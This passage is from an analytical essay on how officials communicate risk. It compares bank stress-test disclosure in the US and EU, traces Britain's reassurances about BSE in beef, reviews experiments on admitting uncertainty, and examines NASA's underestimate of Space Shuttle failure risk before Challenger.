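The initial market reaction was positive. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reported in *EU bank stress tests* (2010) that European bank shares rose 2% on the first trading day after the results and that the cost of insuring the banks' debts fell by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. Unlike the American figures, these are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. Bank shares had also been doing well for weeks before the results, possibly because investors expected them to be good.

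*How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (Candelon and Sy, 2015) used event studies to compare the American and European tests of 2009 to 2013. The American test of 2009 had a large positive effect, and only the 2011 European test drew a significant negative reaction. The calm reaction in July 2010 is therefore poor evidence that the results were right. It may partly reflect the disclosure of each bank's government bond holdings, which was the most useful part of the release because investors who thought the test's markdowns were too small could apply their own.

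### Why a backstop makes candour affordable

*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) attributes the difference between the two tests to what each government could afford. In its model, outsiders know roughly what share of banks are strong, but can't tell the strong banks from the weak ones, or "lemons".

If outsiders think nearly all banks are strong, every bank can borrow cheaply to make new investments. If they are less confident, lenders charge all banks a higher rate to allow for the weak ones, and strong banks stop investing because borrowing is too expensive. If confidence falls further, depositors run. Publishing stress test results raises confidence in some banks and lowers it in others, so lending to the strong ones revives, but depositors may run on the weak ones.

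An invented example has two banks, one strong and one weak. Each would claim to be the strong one, so outsiders need a supervisor to tell them which is which. Each can borrow $100 million for a project with an even chance of returning $220 million or nothing, which averages $110 million. Only the strong bank could repay the loan if its project failed. Each bank's depositors can withdraw $100 million now or wait for $130 million. The strong bank can pay them either way. The weak bank's existing assets will be worth $110 million if it keeps them, but would fetch only $20 million in a hurried sale.

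Suppose first that the government says nothing. Lenders who can't tell the banks apart will be repaid three times in four, so they must charge 133 to break even. The strong bank won't pay 133 for a project worth 110, so it doesn't invest, and the economy loses the 10 that the project would have added. The weak bank still borrows, even at a higher rate, because its owners have nothing left to lose. Depositors don't withdraw, because even if all the others ran, a group that left would get 60 on average and one that waited would get 65.

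If the government publishes the results, the strong bank can borrow at 100 and goes ahead with its project. But the weak bank's depositors run. The hurried sale destroys 90, and the weak bank's project, worth another 10, never starts.

With a backstop, the government publishes the results and guarantees the weak bank's deposits. No depositors run, so both projects go ahead. The government pays 20 if the weak bank's project fails, so it pays 10 on average.

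| Policy | Value lost | Average cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Publish without a backstop | 100 | 0 |
| Publish and guarantee deposits | 0 | 10 |
| Say nothing and subsidize loans | 0 | 35 |

In this example, publishing is the best choice if the government can afford a guarantee, but does more harm than staying quiet if it can't. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues prove a more general version, in which governments that can raise money more cheaply disclose at least as much as others.

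The last row of the table shows an alternative for a government that fears runs. The government lends each bank 100 in return for a promised 110, the most that the strong bank will pay. The strong bank repays 110 and the weak one 55 on average, so the government loses 35 of the 200 it lent. This costs more than the guarantee, but a cautious government might still prefer it, because real governments don't know how many banks are weak, and a guarantee that is cheap on average could be ruinous if most of them are. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues show with simulations that, for this reason, poorer governments can end up spending more on average than richer ones. The American experience fits this well, since the Treasury's offer of capital helped make a severe test possible and then went unused.

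A government can also compromise by publishing the results of a test that many weak banks pass. Such a test causes fewer runs, but a pass is weaker evidence that a bank is strong. Suppose that 80% of banks are strong and that strong banks always pass. If 90% of weak banks fail, a pass raises the probability that a bank is strong from 80% to 98%. If only 10% of weak banks fail, a pass raises it to just 82%.

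### Other explanations

Faria-e-Castro and colleagues cite the difference between the two tests as a motivation for their model, so that difference isn't independent evidence for the model. The two cases also differed in other ways.

In both tests, the adverse scenario put economic growth about three percentage points below the forecast over two years, although the European scenario is often remembered as soft. The tests differed in what supervisors assumed would follow. The Europeans projected two-year losses of 4.4% on lending to companies and 2.1% on lending to households, against 9.1% on all loans in America. Some of that gap may reflect better loans in Europe, but Ireland's second test suggests that leniency played a part in the Irish figures. The European test's exclusion of government default may also have had a political cause. EU governments had set up a rescue fund that May to prevent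 defaults, and publishing a test that assumed one would have undercut that effort.

A stronger rival explanation is that Europe made national supervisors responsible for testing their own countries' banks. A national supervisor may be reluctant to announce that its country's banks are the weak ones. CEBS provided common scenarios and reviewed the results, but many large banks used their own models. Candelon and Sy concluded that how a test is governed can matter more to investors than technical features such as the pass mark.

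Later European tests don't settle the question, because each had more than one possible reason to be rigorous. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues judge the European Central Bank's 2014 review of banks' asset quality to have been about as rigorous as the American tests. By then Europe had much stronger backstops, a condition for rigorous tests in their model, but a central authority had also replaced the national ones. Before Ireland's test of March 2011, the rescue had set aside up to €35 billion for banks, so the government had money to cover losses the test might reveal. But the foreign lenders had also insisted on a rigorous test.

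Timing also helped the Americans. By May 2009 markets were recovering, and Timothy Geithner, by then Treasury secretary, acknowledged that fears of a worse recession had eased. The recovery probably explains much of the test's good reputation, but not all of it, since tested banks gained 7.9% around the results, after allowing for the sector's movement, compared with 2.5% for the next fifty largest banks. The European test came early in a debt crisis that got worse over the next two years.

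Several EU governments had money ready for their banks before the results came out, but a backstop also has to be affordable. Ireland had guaranteed most of its banks' debts in 2008, and that guarantee helped push the state itself into needing a rescue. The evidence fits the view that a government needs a credible backstop before it will publish very bad news in a panic, but even a government with the money may have supervisors who would rather not look for problems.

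### Stress tests in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve now tests large banks every year and still publishes figures for each. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that 32 banks would lose more than $708 billion in a severe recession and still have more than the minimum capital. Their combined capital ratio would fall by 1.6 percentage points. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes this mild result to an interest-rate floor in the scenario, which raised the banks' projected income, rather than to better loans.

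Stress tests have become more open about their methods. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models in full and to invite comments on them and on each year's scenarios. Outsiders could then spot a lenient assumption more easily, but banks could also arrange their portfolios to suit the models.

The consequences of a bad result have become weaker, at least for now. In February 2026 the Fed voted to leave its test-based capital buffers unchanged until 2027, when it can calculate them with models revised after public comment (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bank that did badly in 2026 therefore faced no immediate increase in its buffer, whereas a bank with a shortfall in 2009 had six months to raise the money. The Treasury also makes no standing offer of capital to accompany the annual test, though banks have less need of one outside a panic.

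The European Banking Authority took over from CEBS in 2011 and usually tests banks every two years, most recently in 2025. It still publishes each bank's results but no longer sets a pass mark.

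## British beef and BSE, 1986 to 1996

In late 1986 pathologists at the British government's Central Veterinary Laboratory identified a new cattle disease. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") leaves microscopic holes in the brain and kills the animal. For most of the next ten years ministers and their medical advisers told the public that beef was safe, partly because they feared how people would react to a weaker assurance. On 20 March 1996 they announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom, according to the National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit in Edinburgh. The most recent death was in 2016.

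A new government set up the BSE Inquiry in January 1998 under a senior judge, Lord Phillips. The inquiry spent more than two years establishing who had known what. It published its evidence along with its 16-volume report, so outsiders can compare what officials wrote to each other with what they told the public.

### Silence, then "remote"

The government at first said as little as possible about the disease. The laboratory's head pathologist marked his first note on it "Confidential". In 1987 a government vet got his superior's approval to publish a letter about his findings in the *Veterinary Record*, a professional journal. Later that week the superior withdrew permission "because of possible effects on exports and the political implications". Field vets were also instructed not to discuss the disease with research institutes or universities. The microbiologist Hugh Pennington quotes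 both the withdrawal and the instruction in *The BSE Inquiry*, his review of the report for the London Review of Books.

By 24 February 1988 ministers knew that some civil servants were worried about a link between BSE and human health, and they did not tell the public. Nick Brown, a later agriculture minister, gave Parliament that date in a debate (Hansard, 2001). Brown's party had been in opposition at the time, but he said he was keeping to Phillips's findings.

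That year the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party on the disease. The working party left out everyone who had worked on diseases of this type. Southwood said its members wanted to avoid people involved in a controversy over what the infectious agent was. Phillips thought leaving these people out was a mistake.

Southwood's group reasoned by analogy with scrapie, a similar disease in sheep. Cattle seemed to be catching BSE from feed that contained ground-up animal remains, and the most likely source was sheep with scrapie. People had eaten such sheep for two centuries, and studies had found no sign that doing so gave them Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), the most similar human disease. If BSE was scrapie in cattle, beef should be safe too.

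The argument had two weak points. Nobody had shown that BSE came from scrapie, and one of the most important tests, feeding scrapie-infected material to cows, did not begin until 1997. Even if BSE came from sheep, it had already changed by moving into cattle. Richard Lacey and Stephen Dealler, microbiologists in Leeds, asked why a disease that had crossed one species barrier so efficiently could not cross another. A parliamentary committee disparaged Lacey in 1990. Phillips later judged some of the two men's conclusions speculative, extreme or wrong, but found that many had proved right.

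The Southwood report, published in February 1989, concluded that the risk of transmission to humans "appeared remote". It gave no number, and readers interpret such words very differently. But it said that the evidence was sparse, and that if its assessment was wrong "the implications would be extremely serious". In November 1989 the government banned brain, spinal cord and certain other cattle organs from human food, going further than Southwood had recommended.

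Officials then repeated the word "remote" for seven years without the warning that accompanied it. According to Phillips, they cited the report as though it had demonstrated the point with scientific certainty, when its conclusion was a provisional opinion.

### From "remote" to "no conceivable risk"

In May 1990 vets announced that a pet cat had died of a disease like BSE, which suggested that the infection could spread to another species through food. Some schools stopped serving beef. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, responded by offering his small daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. The same day Sir Donald Acheson, the chief medical officer for England, said that beef "can be eaten safely by everyone", including children and hospital patients.

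Alarm rose again in late 1995. Doctors had reported CJD in two British teenagers, although the disease normally strikes people in their sixties. Sir Bernard Tomlinson, an eminent brain pathologist, said he had given up hamburgers. In December Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told a television interviewer there was "no conceivable risk" from the beef then on sale. Days later the prime minister, John Major, told Parliament there was no scientific evidence that BSE could be transmitted to humans.

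Major's sentence was a defensible description of the research, but a listener deciding whether to buy mince would have taken it as evidence of safety. It was much weaker evidence than it sounded, because the incubation period could last many years. If people had caught BSE in the 1980s, few would yet have fallen ill.

Official statements became more confident as the evidence became more worrying. Ministers also went further than their own officials advised, and Brown told Parliament that Phillips had called this a mistake.

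On 20 March 1996 Dorrell himself announced that the government's expert committee had examined ten unusual cases of CJD, all in people under 42, and thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban. Even then, the chief medical officer, now Sir Kenneth Calman, ended a recorded message to the public by saying he would go on eating beef.

### The inquiry's finding

Newspapers took one word from the Phillips report, "sedation". Phillips wrote that from the first confidential note to Calman's recorded message, officials and ministers had followed "an approach whose object was sedation". The word makes the case sound like a cover-up, but the formal conclusions are more exact:

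- "The Government did not lie to the public about BSE."
- It believed that the risks to humans were remote.
- Because it believed this, it was "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction".
- "This campaign of reassurance was a mistake."

According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government failed to tell the public that the likelihood of transmission to humans now looked different, though it did not conceal the growing knowledge that cast doubt on the scrapie theory. Some statements that beef was safe also left out the condition that slaughterhouses had to be removing the dangerous organs properly, so people took them to mean that BSE could not infect humans at all.

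Officials had evidence only that beef was safe if the controls worked. Phillips criticized the chief medical officers of England and Scotland for saying it was safe without stating that condition. Deirdre Hine, the chief medical officer for Wales, and her colleagues had objected to the categorical statements. A medical officer at the Department of Health replied that he saw no "particular Welsh 'angle'" and was surprised at the Welsh group's effort to challenge more senior people.

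The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* reported that officials wanted both to prevent consumer panic and to protect beef exports. The blocked letter of 1987 is direct evidence of concern about exports. For the later years, the inquiry put more weight on fear of over-reaction, and it rejected the charge that the agriculture ministry had a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. The two motives are hard to separate because a panic would also have ruined the farmers.

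Families of the dead thought Phillips's verdict was too lenient. One couple asked, through their member of Parliament, why nobody was standing trial. Phillips had listed individual mistakes: 38 by doctors, vets and scientists, 17 by other civil servants and only four by ministers. But he warned that readers looking for someone to blame would be disappointed. On his evidence, most of these people believed their statements but made them too confidently, as the Federal Reserve did in 2007.

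### Reassuring the people who enforce the rules

Official reassurance weakened enforcement of the ban on cattle organs before anyone discovered that the reassurance was wrong. The ban depended on slaughterhouse workers to cut out every piece of spinal cord and on inspectors to check. They heard the same reassurance as the public. The inquiry found that the government had not explained the possible danger to them either, and that enforcement was less rigorous because many believed "that BSE was not a potential threat to human life".

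In 1995, six years into the ban, government vets making unannounced visits found carcasses that had passed inspection with pieces of spinal cord still attached. Some of this tissue could have reached food through mechanically recovered meat, a paste that machines strip from bones, including the spine. In December, the government banned the use of cattle spines to make this paste.

The advice to schools is a smaller example. In November 1989 officials first seriously considered whether children should keep dissecting cows' eyeballs, since eyes are an extension of the brain. Scotland advised schools against the practice within three months. In England the education department wrote three drafts over two years and issued its guidance in December 1992. Phillips blamed the delay partly on sedation and partly on a civil service habit of endlessly polishing documents.

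An official statement can change the probability of disaster, which the simple model of a minister deciding whether to warn treats as fixed. Reassurance about beef did damage by weakening the precautions it relied on, though in other cases, such as bank runs, candour can be the trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers who think spinal cord might kill someone remove 99% of it, and workers who think the rule is a formality remove 90%. The second group lets ten times as much through.

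Nobody can say how many of the 178 deaths followed from this. Many of the infections probably happened before the 1989 ban, and some perhaps before anyone had heard of BSE. Clare Tomkins, who died of vCJD in 1998 at about 25, had been a vegetarian since 1985, so if she caught it from meat, no announcement could have prevented it.

### How often people panic

British officials assumed that speaking frankly would cause panic. Disaster researchers have looked for panic since the 1950s and found little of it. Enrico Quarantelli, a sociologist who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in Ohio, defined panic in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people ignore one another and don't think. He found that people panic only when they believe that they are about to be trapped, that they can do nothing about it and that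 nobody will help. In *The Sociology of Panic* (2001), after half a century of fieldwork, he still considered it very rare.

Lee Clarke, another sociologist, gave a well-known example in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002). On 11 September 2001, about 99% of the people in the World Trade Center below where the aircraft struck got out alive, which would have been impossible if they had fought each other on the stairs. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Caron Chess argued that researchers should pay more attention to the people in charge, who may fear panic where none is likely, cause it, or panic themselves.

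President Trump stated this fear unusually plainly. On 7 February 2020 he told the journalist Bob Woodward, in a recorded interview, that the new coronavirus was deadlier than even a severe flu. On 26 February he told reporters that it was "like a flu". In March he told Woodward that he had wanted to play the virus down "because I don't want to create a panic". His public statements contradicted his private view of the danger. Phillips did not find that the British ministers had contradicted their private views in public.

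The research is less of an answer to officials than it looks, though, because it defines panic narrowly. A minister of agriculture worries that millions of people will calmly stop buying beef, not that shoppers will trample each other. People do sometimes react to bad news far out of proportion to the danger.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. The advice applied to about 3,500 people, but some 144,000 left. They left in an orderly way and later returned. The amount of radiation released turned out to be small.

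A more damaging case began in October 1995, two months before Dorrell's "no conceivable risk". The British government's drug safety committee warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. Many women stopped taking the pill, and about 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales the next year. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) blames the wording. The risk had doubled from about one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000, and pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the pill does. Women who heard "doubled" without the two figures could not compare the risk from the pill with the risk from pregnancy.

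Beef sales give mixed evidence on whether officials were right to fear the public's reaction. Consultants to the government estimated that sales fell by 40% immediately after the March 1996 announcement, and within a week the European Union had banned British beef exports worldwide. By then the beef on sale was almost certainly safer than the beef people had eaten without worry in 1988. Officials could say that their fears had come true, but customers had just learned that years of assurances were unreliable and had no reason to believe a new one. It is impossible to know how they would have responded if officials had told them in 1989 that beef was "probably safe, and here is what we are doing in case it isn't".

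The risk communication consultants Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard call milder responses of this kind "adjustment reactions". *Adjustment Reactions* (2005) describes how people who learn of a new danger often overreact for a while, checking the news constantly and taking precautions they don't yet need, and then settle down. Officials mistake the first few days for the start of a panic and rush to reassure. Sandman and Lanard think a brief overreaction is a rehearsal that leaves people better prepared. They argue from long experience with clients and past crises rather than from controlled comparisons, so the claim that most people settle down quickly is better supported than the claim that the rehearsal helps.

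### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials who do not expect panic may still worry that saying "we aren't sure" will make them sound incompetent. Experimenters can test whether it does by giving similar groups of people differently worded statements.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one with readers of the BBC News website. Participants read a figure, for example on unemployment or migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal caution that the true value might be higher or lower. Both additions made readers see the figure as less certain. Trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the caution was in words, perhaps because a range suggests that someone has measured the uncertainty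 and a verbal caution leaves readers to guess its size.

In *Predicted vCJD mortality in Great Britain*, Ghani, Ferguson and colleagues (2000) calculated that vCJD deaths to date were consistent with an eventual total of 63 to 136,000 cases among people with the most susceptible genes. Such a wide range was embarrassing for experts to publish, but the total has so far stayed within it.

Candour has a clearer downside when officials want people to act than when they publish unemployment figures. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine. Some descriptions disclosed its drawbacks, some disclosed good features, and some were vague and reassuring. People who read about the drawbacks were less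 willing to take the vaccine, but they trusted the health authorities more and believed fewer conspiracy theories than people who read the vague version. Vagueness did not raise acceptance. Disclosing good features worked well on every measure, so officials face a hard choice only when the news is bad.

The BSE officials' real trouble came later, when events contradicted their reassurances. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested a similar situation in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, worded either with certainty or with its uncertainties stated. Everyone then read conflicting information. Intention to get vaccinated and trust in government each fell 0.34 standard deviations further among those who had read the confident announcement (95%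 confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56). This is a modest effect from one small sample. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the confident version would have lost more trust about 60% of the time.

A real case similar to the experiment occurred in July 2021, when President Joe Biden told a televised meeting, "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations." Nine days later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention described an outbreak in Massachusetts in which about three-quarters of 469 cases were in vaccinated people. Biden could have accurately said that the vaccines protected very well against severe illness, which remained true.

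The two COVID-19 experiments fit together in a short sum. Let a be the acceptance an official loses at once by being candid, L the additional acceptance that a confident official loses if bad news arrives later, and q the probability that it does. Candour leaves acceptance higher on average when

q × L > a.

If candour lowers acceptance by 3 percentage points now, and overconfidence lowers it by 12 later if bad news comes (invented figures), candour is better for acceptance only when the chance of bad news is above 25%. In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues that chance was 100%, because every participant got the bad news. Officials who sincerely think a danger is remote will put the chance near zero, so sounding certain will look better for acceptance. This is roughly what happened with beef. An official who cares only about acceptance therefore has a standing reason to overstate even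 a sincere belief. The case for candour has to include what this calculation omits, such as slaughterhouse workers' need to know why a rule matters and people's wish to decide for themselves what to eat.

Later experiments have found the same mixture of benefits and drawbacks. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and the quality of the evidence. On vaccines, British readers trusted the two versions equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated. On nuclear power, they trusted the balanced message more but were more in favour of nuclear power after reading the persuasive one. On both subjects, people who started out neutral or hostile, whom a reassuring official most needs to reach, found the balanced message more trustworthy.

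The effect of admitting uncertainty also depends on the kind of uncertainty. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or positive effects on audiences, whereas reports of disagreement among experts often had negative ones. A ministry facing Lacey and Dealler in 1990 might well have lost some trust by acknowledging the dispute. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists and their research* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024), however, found a benefit when scientists admitted the limits of their own knowledge. Across five studies with 2,034 people, participants trusted scientists more, and were more willing to follow their recommendations, when the researchers described those scientists as willing to make such admissions.

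Nearly all of these experiments measure what people say within minutes of reading a single message, often about an imaginary product. None follows the same people through years of official statements like those the ministry made to the British public. The experiments are good evidence that a numerical range does little damage to trust, but weaker evidence about how much trust candour builds over a decade.

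## NASA's failure estimate for the Space Shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, whereas British officials called the risk from beef "remote" and never said how remote. NASA flew the Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft, from 1981 to 2011. On 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, the Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

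President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission under former secretary of state William Rogers to investigate. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's working engineers had put the risk closer to 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that management's figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

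### Where the two figures came from

The best evidence for the higher figure was a count of past launches. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, studied nearly 2,900 rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Some of those failures came from early faults in new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle also had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

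NASA officials disregarded this record. In a February 1985 safety document, they argued that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

NASA needed a risk estimate because it planned to use the Shuttle to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe carrying plutonium. Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the first study found solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that these risk levels were arbitrary. A separate study by NASA's Johnson Space Center put the risk of booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

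The risk analysts Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) note that no formal analysis supported that last number, and that the overall risk of losing a Shuttle would have been about one in several thousand. The famous figure may therefore have begun as a guess about one component, although Feynman heard managers use it for the main engines too. A figure for one part is a poor estimate for the whole vehicle. The Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* cited a report that any of 1,232 parts on the Shuttle Discovery could end a mission by breaking. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking, the chance that at least one would break would be 1.22%, close to the engineers' estimate.

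Jones traces NASA's distaste for calculating the probability of failure to the Apollo Moon programme. One analysis had put Apollo's chance of success below 5%, and NASA's administrator, fearing that "the numbers could do irreparable harm", stopped the work. Apollo then succeeded, which seemed to prove him right. Jones calls the administrator's decision the fundamental cause of the Challenger accident, but this is hard to establish, because a realistic estimate might not have changed a design that politics and cost had already shaped.

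### What 24 clean flights could show

Before Challenger's last launch, managers could cite 24 flights without a loss. If each flight has a probability p of loss, the probability of n flights in a row without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The last row of the table shows a much higher risk, close to NASA's later estimate for those flights.

| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 clean flights | Chance of 24 clean flights and then a loss |
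|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 99.98% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 78.6% | 0.79% |
| 1 in 10 | 8.0% | 0.80% |

The clean record had a 99.98% chance of occurring under management's figure and a 78.6% chance under the engineers', so it was about 1.3 times as likely under management's. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally plausible should have been only 56% confident in management's after seeing that record.

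A loss is 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 as under management's estimate of 1 in 100,000. The earlier flights without a loss had favored management's estimate by a factor of 1.27, so the full record favors the engineers' estimate by odds of nearly 800 to 1 (1,000 divided by 1.27). The Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) still barely differs, at 0.040 for management and 0.039 for the engineers.

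Because management had stated a number, evidence could in principle refute its claim. But no realistic number of successful flights would have confirmed or refuted it, and the first strong evidence against it came from a flight on which seven people died.

Statisticians use a short rule to work out how much a clean record can support. Take the highest value of p at which n clean flights would still have a 5% chance of happening:

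(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, after n flights without failure, the 95% upper limit on the risk of failure per flight is about 3/n. For 24 flights the limit is 12.5% (11.7% without the approximation), so the record was compatible with losing a Shuttle on one flight in nine. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without failure, or 12,500 years of flying at the 24 flights a year it hoped to reach. Even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 would have required about 300 flights without failure.

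### NASA's later estimates

NASA put the risk of failure at 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988, according to The New York Times (2005). As the agency regained confidence, its estimate fell in stages to 1 in 254 in 1998. New studies then raised it to 1 in 123. In February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven people. Foam from the fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch.

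NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If management's original figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. With a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight, that chance would have been 39%.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) of NASA's Johnson Space Center used what the agency had learned in 30 years to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives her result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A newspaper account quoted in Westgard's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (2011) gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over those 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell sharply only after the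 accidents.

If this is right, the engineers also underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten, and NASA was lucky to reach its 25th flight without a loss. We can't tell from the flight record whether it is right, because 24 successful flights followed by a loss are almost exactly as likely at a failure rate of 1 in 10 as at 1 in 100, as the table shows.

Hamlin also had the benefit of hindsight, since the model included both accidents. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. So an honest, thorough analyst in 1985 might have published a figure of about 1 in 50, which would have been wrong but far more useful than 1 in 100,000.

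### Damaged seals and safety margins

Evidence from the boosters could have warned NASA in time. Workers assembled each booster from steel segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. On Challenger, in unusually cold weather, a joint leaked and the escaping flame reached the fuel tank.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* records the damage to the O-rings flight by flight. After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. In February 1984, two more rings came back burned. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and showed in a laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and continued to fly.

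In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April. The main ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Only the backup ring, itself damaged, had held the gas in.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded with a formal "launch constraint" and then waived it for six flights in a row. Challenger flew without a recorded waiver because staff had mistakenly marked the problem as closed. Thiokol had asked for the closure while it was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, told Rogers that he had been asked to request it.

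Mulloy explained the 0.171 inches by saying that the pressure test before launch had been too weak to reveal a ring that wasn't sealing. Raising the test pressure was supposed to fix this, but the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in two steps, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

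Feynman objected most to the language of safety margins. Officials had noted that the erosion of a ring on one flight reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and they called this "a safety factor of three". A bridge designed to carry three times its expected load has a safety factor of three. But Feynman wrote that if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any cracking.

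Managers also misread the effect of cold. The night before the launch, they looked at temperatures only for the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. Rings in the joints between booster segments had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The joint on Challenger was at about 31°F. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest earlier flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the commission chose the dividing line after the accident, but Thiokol had linked damage to cold almost a year before the accident.

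### Schedule, money and belief

NASA had promoted the Shuttle as routine and economical transport, and in 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, although the Rogers Commission found that nine a year already strained the system. Budget cuts took $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that managers wanted for supplies and spare parts, so technicians took 45 parts from other Shuttles to prepare Challenger. NASA formally reviewed Challenger's readiness while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit, too early to consider the O-ring damage from that flight.

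The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. Within NASA, anyone who called the joints unsafe was asking the agency to accept a large, immediate setback, grounding its fleet and missing its targets, to prevent a disaster that might never happen.

Feynman suggested that management either gave its figure to assure the government of NASA's success and keep its funding, or sincerely believed it. The evidence on the launch favours sincerity. The Rogers Commission concluded that those who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarizes, also blamed mistakes rather than misconduct. She described a "normalization of deviance", in which each flight that survived damage made the damage seem more normal. But Jones adds that NASA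 exaggerated the Shuttle's promised performance to win political support, so wishful thinking at the top and sincere error lower down could both have contributed.

### Counting what happens often

A claim about a very rare disaster can be tested if its author also states what it implies about more common events, such as failures in component tests. By 1986 the Shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights, equivalent to 500 missions for a single engine, and had failed seriously about 16 times. Only three of those failures came in the second half of that running time, so the engines were improving, but Feynman still expected at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. One surprise in that time would be a rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, while managers were claiming 1 in 100,000.

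Feynman thought much better of the team that wrote the flight software. A separate group tried to break each program as a hostile customer would, and the team treated any error found at that stage as very serious, even though it had harmed nobody.

Component tests can show that a safety claim is too optimistic, but they cannot prove that a vehicle is safe. Benjamin and colleagues point out that in both Shuttle accidents one part damaged another, a kind of failure that tests of single parts tend to miss. Flights of the whole vehicle can reveal such interactions before a disaster through precursor events, which are minor, more frequent incidents of the same kind.

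Suppose NASA had said in 1981 that gas would damage the seals between booster segments on no more than one flight in 100. By the tenth flight, in February 1984, such damage had occurred on two flights. If the claim were true, the chance of that would have been 0.4%. NASA would have had strong evidence against its claim almost two years before it lost its first shuttle, Challenger.

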